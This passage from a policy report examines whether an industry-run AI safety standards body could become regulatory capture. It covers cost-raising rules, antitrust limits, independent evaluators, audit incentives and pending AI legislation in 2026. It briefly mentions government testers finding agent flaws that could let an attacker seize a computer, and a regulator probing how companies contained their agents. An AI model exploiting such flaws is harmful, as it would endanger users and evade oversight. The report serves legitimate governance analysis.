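3. Customers, insurers or the law make the standards hard to avoid.
4. The founders therefore gain on their rivals, whether or not safety improves.

AI Central applies this argument to the White House accord of September 2026. The six companies that signed it already have most of the controls they agreed to. If Congress turned the accord into law, mid-sized competitors and developers of open-weight models would have to build those controls from scratch.

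### When a rule helps the company behind it

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can benefit from a rule, or some other measure, that raises its competitors' costs more than its own. Competitors with higher costs charge more or sell less, which lets the company raise its own price even if none of them goes out of business. The company gains if its price rises by more than its average cost.

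Suppose a rule requires developers to run a second model that checks every answer for dangerous content. The founders already do something similar, so the rule costs them one extra cent per hundred answers and their rivals three. If the rivals' costs set the market price, that price rises by three cents, and the founders earn two cents more on every hundred answers they still sell.

The critics' argument is somewhat weaker when the cost is fixed. Suppose every developer has to pay $50 million a year for an audit. A small laboratory that earned $60 million before the audit stays in business, and it has no new reason to raise its prices because the audit costs the same however much it sells, so the three founders each lose $50 million and gain nothing.

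A laboratory that earned only $30 million closes. If the founders divide its $200 million of sales equally and keep 40 cents of each dollar as profit, each gains about $27 million, which is less than the audit costs. They gain more than they spend only if at least two such laboratories close. Fixed costs therefore help founders only when those costs force rivals out or stop new ones from starting.

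Regulation often favors large companies. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found this for American workplace-safety and pollution rules in *Predation through Regulation* (1987). In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 per cent soon after the EU's 2018 privacy law took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so Google's relative position improved. European legislators wrote that law, so a rule can help a large company that did not design it.

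Other costs grow with sales. If a review delays every new model by a month, the company with the most customers probably loses the most revenue. Some developers cannot follow certain rules, however much they spend. For example, a company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and switch it off, but a developer of open-weight models can do neither once people have downloaded them. The wording of a standard may therefore affect competition more than the cost of an audit does.

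### How companies have used standards bodies

Two American court cases show that companies sometimes use safety standards against competitors. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, which made safety devices for boilers, faced a new competitor called Hydrolevel. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the engineering society committee that interpreted the national boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman sent a reply that implied Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

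The other case concerned pipes that protect electrical wiring. In 1980, to keep plastic pipe out of the national electrical code, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the fire-safety association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The association rejected plastic pipe by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a damages award to a plastic-pipe maker.

Both codes were formally voluntary, but state and local governments had written them into law. The steel companies also succeeded because anyone could join the association, so open membership doesn't prevent capture if members can pack a vote.

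Companies usually gain influence in subtler ways. In *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008), Aija Leiponen studied the body that writes mobile-phone standards and found that companies contributed more to its specifications if they also worked with their peers in outside consortia. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may gain a similar advantage by meeting for months before the Authority opens. But in *Scanning the Commons?* (2009), David Waguespack and Lee Fleming found that start-ups that took part in an open internet standards body were more likely to go public or be acquired. This suggests that small companies can also benefit from a body that lets them in, although stronger start-ups may have been more likely to attend.

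A founder can also profit from a rule that does a lot of good. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, endorsed international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes, and the limits also protected the ozone layer. Evidence that founders would profit from an AI standard is therefore a reason to examine its requirements closely, but not enough to reject it.

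### From FINRA to the Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry-run body that would set and enforce rules for its members. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA and some have representatives on its board, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules, which by law may not burden competition unnecessarily.

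Under Hassabis's plan, a body with American government backing would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and deception. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. TechCentral reports that the rule would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, the body could also slow the industry if necessary.

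These terms answer part of the critics' argument, since the exemption would spare start-ups the fixed costs and the founders would not control the board. The comparison with FINRA is less reassuring, because FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, whereas the AI body's main job would be to test new models before release. Google could also dominate an organisation of three firms more easily than any broker can dominate FINRA, which has 3,000.

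The Straits Times reports that Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Small developers would save the cost of their own tests if the body used this money to test models for free, but the money wouldn't help them if the body charged every developer the same fee.

The White House considered a public-private version and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. Stan reports that it lacked support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises The Information's report of 24 September, links the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It also reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

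The three companies' working group drew up a narrower plan. The Authority would support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. A centre in the Commerce Department already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

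The people under discussion for chief executive or chair included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached all of them. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but both would have conflicts of interest, because the Authority might have to accredit METR and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

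By December the Authority was still only a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no announcement by the founders or the Authority supports this. According to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair and no longer its chief executive, told a Dublin conference in October that the world would eventually need an international standards body. His remark is only weak evidence that the Authority had not opened, because he may have meant a broader body.

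### What the objectors want

Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that delaying a model's release by even a month would risk America's lead over China. He also thinks laboratories already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He and President Trump discussed the proposed regulator by phone in August. Politico obtained two anonymous accounts of the call, The Next Web reports. Zuckerberg opposed the regulator in one account, while in the other he wanted the regulator's officials to share the president's preference for light regulation but did not ask Trump to change his position.

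A month's delay would hurt Meta, which is trying to catch up with the leaders and has released open-weight models it cannot recall. Meta rejected the EU code of practice in 2025 but signed the White House accord in 2026, which calls for outside audits but gives nobody the power to hold back a model. The simplest explanation is that Zuckerberg mainly objects to enforceable delay, though his concern about China may be sincere. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia could lose chip sales if development slowed.

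David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, dismissed the regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the queues for an American driving licence. He prefers something like the Motion Picture Association's voluntary film ratings, which he says kept the government from intervening more. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups have reason to oppose barriers to entry. But the association belongs to the big studios, and many cinemas will not show a film with its harshest rating. Independent film-makers have long complained that its raters are harsher on them than on the studios, so his alternative faces much the same objection as the Authority.

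In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. He said he wanted guardrails too, but disputed who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere's record of joining voluntary safety agreements makes his support for guardrails believable. The company also competes with the three founders for business customers, so it would lose out if those customers started asking for a certificate that Cohere had no say in.

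Smaller laboratories had already raised this concern about a separate White House framework. That voluntary framework, agreed in August, lets the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that open-weight models seemed to fall outside it. Being outside it could help the developers of these models catch up, because they would face fewer requirements, but it could also push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved".

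The founders' supporters have some good replies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, and turned to a private one after the White House told them to reach an agreement themselves. The planned tests would also depend on what a model can do, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. A rule that held back unsafe models would hurt the founders first, since their models are among the most capable.

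The founders' original preference for federal oversight also fits the critics' explanation, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would prefer a legally binding standard to a private one they could ignore. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator controlled by the White House. A body that did this would satisfy Gomez if it were truly independent, but the companies it judged would probably still have to fund it.

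### Leaving Meta out

李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the Authority's first round of evaluations. This counts against the critics' argument, because if the first standards bind only the founders, they raise the founders' costs but not their rivals'. Meta would even benefit if a review delayed a competing model for a month.

The founders could still gain in other ways. Hospitals or banks might prefer models that the Authority had evaluated, much as smaller laboratories feared would happen under the White House framework. The standards could also apply to Meta later, once its models passed a capability threshold set by the Authority, and Meta would then face rules that others had written. Founders who wanted to capture the process might well keep rivals out while drafting the standards and bring them in once enforcement began.

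A more innocent explanation is also possible. The working group had not settled what counts as a frontier model, and three companies can agree more easily than ten. The group had not decided who could join, so the first scope is only weak evidence that the founders meant to exclude their rivals. If Meta or Cohere asked to help with the drafting and the founders refused, that would be stronger evidence.

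The Authority would not be the only body setting standards. The six signatories of the White House accord, including Meta, promised to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. CNA reports that they have since agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Signatories of the Paris call, including Cohere and Mistral, have also promised to develop common technical standards.

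These alternatives make capture harder but could weaken the standards. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole show why a company would take its product to the most lenient certifier whose approval customers still trust. If customers could not tell a strict AI standard from a weak one, developers would have little reason to choose the strict one.

No law, insurer or large group of customers required anyone to follow the Authority's standards in December 2026, and its enforcement powers were undecided. The critics' weakest premise was therefore that its standards would be hard to avoid. But the White House accord allows for its measures to become law in time, and an existing standard would be a convenient starting point for legislators.

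### Where antitrust law draws the line

American antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits. Courts usually judge joint research and standard-setting by comparing the benefits with the harm to competition.

A safety purpose gives an agreement among competitors only limited protection under antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down together might have to make nearly the same claim.

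Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes exchanges of technical safety information from exchanges about how companies compete. The table applies this distinction to joint AI work. The risk levels are approximate because courts look closely at the facts of each arrangement.

| Joint activity | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks, attack methods or incident reports | Low | The information helps companies defend their systems and need not reveal business plans |
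| Building a common safety test | Usually low | Companies can still decide separately what to release |
| Setting a standard that models must meet before release | Moderate | It may keep a competitor's product off the market |
| Exchanging release dates, training budgets or details of unreleased models | High | Each company could adjust its plans to match its rivals' |
| Agreeing to slow development | Highest | Customers would get fewer or later products |

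A company can slow down on its own without breaking this law, even if it hopes others will follow. Having rivals test each other's models before release, as Musk suggested, would be riskier than the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, because it could reveal what a rival was about to launch. The 2025 exchange involved models already on sale. An intermediary could reduce this risk by running the tests itself and giving each company only its own results.

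AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that Project Glasswing also carries a risk. An analysis in ProMarket argued that the partners' exclusive access to Anthropic's model might be an illegal restraint of trade. The project's purpose was defensive, but being left out could put a company at a disadvantage.

Antitrust law can also prevent companies from agreeing to do less for safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop the alleged conduct. AI developers could similarly agree that none of them would adopt a costly safeguard before the others, so any antitrust exemption would need to exclude such agreements.

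### What protection the companies have asked for

Amodei asked in September for a limited waiver to let companies coordinate on safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a bigger request, saying that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. It is often already legal for companies to write safety standards together, but they might need an exemption to agree to slow down.

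Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, it "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Two former antitrust officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption, and Kanter argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* agrees that the companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

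If they are right, the companies could get most of what they need without an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that the department was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cybersecurity threats so that it covers AI. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A company that wanted only to share safety information had good reason to accept his offer.

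Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The answer may reassure them, but private parties could still sue, and only Congress can create a true exemption.

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk for some joint work. A 1984 law, later extended, requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research. Companies that notify the government in advance and then lose a lawsuit generally pay ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages. A 2004 law gave similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies taking part in them. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, offer fair procedures and appeals, and work by consensus. The Authority might qualify if it admitted its founders' rivals, but probably not if three companies kept the decisions to themselves.

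FINRA's model depends partly on supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission. American courts have shielded some stock-exchange rules from antitrust claims because the Commission oversees them. A private Authority could not count on this protection, so its founders would take a greater legal risk than under the version that stalled in the White House.

The general rules are also unsettled. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included safe zones for certain joint projects. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued them by July. One submission proposed a safe zone for research collaborations with a combined market share below 25 per cent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together would probably exceed that share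 in any market for frontier models.

That request for comments was a policy inquiry, not an investigation of the AI companies. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the antitrust division, about the companies' joint work against unauthorised copying. He said the division was monitoring the AI industry but would not discuss the arrangement itself. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating how AI companies contained their agents and disclosed incidents. By December, neither agency had publicly accused the three founders of colluding on safety standards.

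### How to recognise capture

Capture and public-spirited leadership should lead to different rules once the Authority opens. The table lists four things to look for, along with the plans known as of December 2026.

| Feature | Would suggest capture | Would suggest public spirit | Plans so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry terms | Founders can refuse a qualified rival | Any developer that meets published conditions can join, and can appeal a refusal | Undecided |
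| Voting shares | Founders hold a majority or a veto | Independent members hold a majority, and the founders do not choose them alone | Hassabis proposed an independent majority; the Authority's own rules are unknown |
| Cost of complying | Every developer pays the same, or the rules require systems that only founders have | Fees rise with revenue, and developers can meet a safety goal in different ways | Mostly industry funding in Hassabis's plan; no published fees |
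| Publication | Only members can read the standards or the reasons for them | Anyone can read the standards, objections and votes; only dangerous details stay secret | Undecided |

These signs are more useful together than separately. The steel-pipe makers took over a vote at an association that anyone could join. Low fees would not help an open-weight developer if the standard required it to switch off copies of its model on other people's computers. Publishing a standard would help outsiders comply with it but wouldn't give them a say in changing it.

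Capture would be most likely to show when the body had to make a decision that hurt a founder. For example, an open-weight developer might find a cheaper way to prevent the same misuse as a founder's monitoring system. A body that wanted safety would test the new method and accept it if it worked, but a captured body would have reason to keep requiring the monitoring system, particularly if its founders had already paid for theirs.

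## Governments, foundations and independent evaluators as organisers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face less suspicion over their planned Authority if its organiser sold no AI models. Governments, charitable foundations and independent evaluators already organise a good deal of shared safety work, and they avoid some of the problems companies have.

A developer that pays for a shared test may be helping its rivals release their next models sooner. A foundation has no customers to lose to them. It may also pay for work that mainly benefits the public, which the industry would neglect even if all the developers merged into one company.

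An independent evaluator can also test competing companies' models without sharing one company's secrets with another. It can warn a company that its safeguards are weaker than average without revealing how the others built theirs. Six companies that test each other's models in pairs need 15 arrangements, but only six if they all use the same evaluator. Each company has to trust one evaluator instead of five competitors, although a leak from that evaluator could expose all six.

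Governments can force a company to take part. A foundation can offer money and an evaluator can lend its reputation, but a company that wants neither can ignore both.

Outsiders have trouble getting access to the models, though. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an international project that would give leading researchers the computing power and models to work on AI safety. They warned that the project could struggle to get adequate access, and that it might not be worth drawing safety researchers away from the leading laboratories. Outside money can also displace company money. In the budget model, a foundation's grant of 10 raised total funding by only 5.

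### Government institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million, and by the end of that year it had tested more than 30 advanced models. No law obliged developers to submit their models, but the institute offered them expert testing for free. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that OpenAI and the institute tested GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, a claim that might have been less credible coming from OpenAI alone.

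In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It began with £15 million and partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total passed £27 million and the institute announced the first 60 grants. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The project has roughly three times as much money as the AI Safety Fund, and a government institute rather than an industry body runs it.

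OpenAI gave money to a project after a government had already committed funds, which doesn't fit the simplest account of crowding out, in which public funding reduces private giving. The company may have wanted the credit, or trusted the project more because of the government's commitment. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI spent less on its own alignment research because of the gift.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the predecessor test their models before and after release. By November, the British and American institutes had published their results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory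 Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024).

In return for access, the companies get help finding security flaws. In 2025, CAISI's testers found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This help gives a developer a reason to take part even if it cares little about the rest of the industry.

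Politics has disrupted CAISI, however. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* recounts that a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic became its head in 2026, and that senior officials fired him within days. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the time the government was deciding how to respond to Mythos. Hyperdimensional's writer helped draft the Trump administration's AI strategy, so he is not a reflexive critic of the administration. Kahn adds that CAISI's experts may not have access to classified information that would help them judge a model's dangers.

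In May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary government testing while company executives were on their way to the ceremony. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the plan, but Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Sacks reportedly feared that the tests would delay releases and that a later administration could make testing compulsory. Soon afterwards, Trump signed an order with a voluntary testing programme. According to Hyperdimensional, the programme worked as a licensing scheme whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials in charge. Companies will find it hard to cooperate with an organiser whose terms change from month to month.

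### Who pays the evaluators

Foundations mostly pay other people to do safety work. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals in 2025. A foundation can pay for a test that no company wants, and its funding doesn't depend on winning elections. But if a few donors supply most of a field's money, they strongly influence which questions people study.

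They may also influence what people are willing to say. Hashim and colleagues report that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claims many safety groups privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but would not sign it for fear of losing relationships or future funding. Hendrycks had signed the statement himself, and nobody can check his claim because he did not name the groups. It is plausible, though, because evaluators need the companies' permission to do much of their work.

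METR depends mainly on donors, including the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that gave it $17 million in 2024. It has said it does not charge AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

| Organiser | Money | Main output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025) | Model tests, free testing software, Alignment Project grants | Developers can refuse access |
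| CAISI | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2024) | Model tests under voluntary agreements | Abrupt changes of policy and staff |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million in one call for proposals (2025) | Grants for research and tests | No power to demand access |
| METR | $17 million from one group of donors (2024) | Risk reports and measurements of what AI agents can do | Needs both donors and the companies' permission |

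The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 sets stricter terms for evaluators than most companies have accepted. It has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and people from evaluation organisations, who would themselves benefit from the terms. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

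| Condition | Arrangements by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No frontier company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes its pay depend on its findings | METR probably qualifies; Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic probably disqualifies it |
| Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them disagree openly | Both companies have admitted several |
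| Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board | METR can publicly dispute redactions; SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues | Untested |
| Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work | METR cannot see Anthropic's model architecture; Apollo sees only what its agreed assessment needs |

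Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditing laws, points out that even independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which she sees as a possible conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). An evaluator that upsets a developer may not get another contract.

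Shared friends and donors can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, objects that METR grew out of a research centre led by Christiano, a former colleague of Amodei who was an early member of a trust that helps govern Anthropic. It adds that donors from the same movement have supported organisations around METR and invested in Anthropic. METR denies that it is too close to the company. Such ties are common in a small field and don't show that METR has softened any finding, but they are a good reason to admit evaluators from outside that circle.

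In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. They also want standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat experiment, in which factories did not choose or pay their auditors, is a promising model, but someone would have to make AI companies accept auditors they hadn't chosen.

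### Which companies volunteer

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checks of developers' safety and security claims and practices by outsiders who use confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

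A company that expects to do badly has little reason to invite an audit, but others might infer this from a refusal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if honest disclosure is free, buyers can assume the worst about any seller that discloses nothing, so every seller except the worst gains by disclosing.

Suppose a large customer would pay $60 million for the safest of six models, $50 million for the next, and so on down to $10 million, if it knew how safe each one was. It doesn't, so it offers each developer the average, $35 million. The developer of the safest model gets an audit to prove that its model is worth $60 million. The average for the other five falls to $30 million, so the second-safest developer gets an audit too. If audits are free, this continues until only the least safe developer has no audit.

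If an audit costs $12 million, only the three safest developers get one. The fourth could prove that its model was worth $30 million, but the customer is already offering $20 million for each of the three unaudited models. The audit would therefore bring in only another $10 million, which is less than it costs.

Real customers may put even less pressure on developers, because they might not notice who has refused an audit, and an accident could mainly hurt other people. Voluntary audits are therefore likely to miss some of the companies that most need them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. That would make refusing more expensive, but it wouldn't influence a developer that didn't need government contracts.

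### The White House accord

The White House began with an invitation. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to do four things:

- monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
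- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had helped found the Frontier Model Forum and would sign the Paris call in November, while xAI joined neither. A president can evidently persuade some companies that an industry body cannot, perhaps because they want government contracts or other favours. But this influence can fade when the president changes or loses interest.

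The companies kept a lot of control over how they carry out these promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and names no single testing method. The signatories declared that the controls were critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The agreement has no deadlines, although the signatories had little reason to omit them if they all believed this.

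The companies agreed on some deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for their controls, according to CNA (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance. They may therefore hire auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors are supposed to apply.

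IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), relaying a Semafor report, reports that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. A company could therefore meet every deadline without monitoring an important danger. Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside evaluators before the December meeting, so the accord's effect should be easier to see at the other signatories, particularly xAI.

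### From invitation to law

Amodei already doubted in 2024 that invitations would be enough. In November, he told a conference that public attention and concerned employees put some pressure on companies, but that nothing ensured they followed their own safety plans. He said testing had to become mandatory, Bloomberg reported. Anthropic was much smaller then, so its plans to sell shares in 2026 cannot have been his original reason for this view.

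Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported rules requiring companies to disclose what they were doing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 among the bills the company backed. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a federal agency that could block dangerous models. The rules would cover developers that used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

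California has begun to organise the supply of evaluators. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a register of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the most advanced developers should have to admit embedded evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the resulting proposals, released on 18 November, include independent monitors inside laboratories and emergency shutdown orders. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. The proposals are not yet law, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with legislators on them from January.

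The main auditing bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Under the July text, large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed it. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (Amuse on X), a licensed organisation would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough, but only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

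Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revised version on 19 November that sets a federal minimum and covers catastrophic risks from recursive self-improvement. Congress had not passed it by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it is still pending when the new Congress meets in January.

The new Congress may be more willing to act, but the president can veto its bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win those votes without weakening the rules, though some narrower measures already have support in both parties.

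### Amodei's case for a mandate

On 30 November Amodei proposed that a federal law include risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and limits on how fast capabilities can advance without better safeguards. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reprinted.

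InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic welcomed the White House accord but argued that even one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. His argument treats safety as a weakest-link good.

Anthropic is doing less voluntarily than Amodei wants the law to require. He proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. A company can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone, as the laboratories in Gan's race model do, so this gap is not necessarily hypocritical. Anthropic has also made a larger sacrifice by delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

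Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture because businesses with small custom models could not afford its fixed costs. Thresholds like those in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of these businesses. But adapting some small models can remove their safeguards, so an exemption that protects competition may leave this danger unaddressed.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments and audits but complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would discover it was wrong.

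### What a mandate leaves undone

A mandate requires free-riders to contribute, so each company can pay knowing the others must too. A law can also make the three least safe developers in the audit example pay for audits they would rather avoid.

A legal requirement cannot ensure that an audit is useful. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework will pass a company that follows a weak one. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate one that it takes more seriously. He worries that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have a federal watchdog check every year whether there were enough independent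 assessors, since a shortage could delay new models or tempt officials to license poor assessors.

Weak enforcement would bring free-riding back. If a company can save $10 million by skipping an audit and has a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined $30 million, the expected fine is only $7.5 million, so skipping the audit pays. Doing the audit becomes cheaper once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three or the fine exceeds $40 million.

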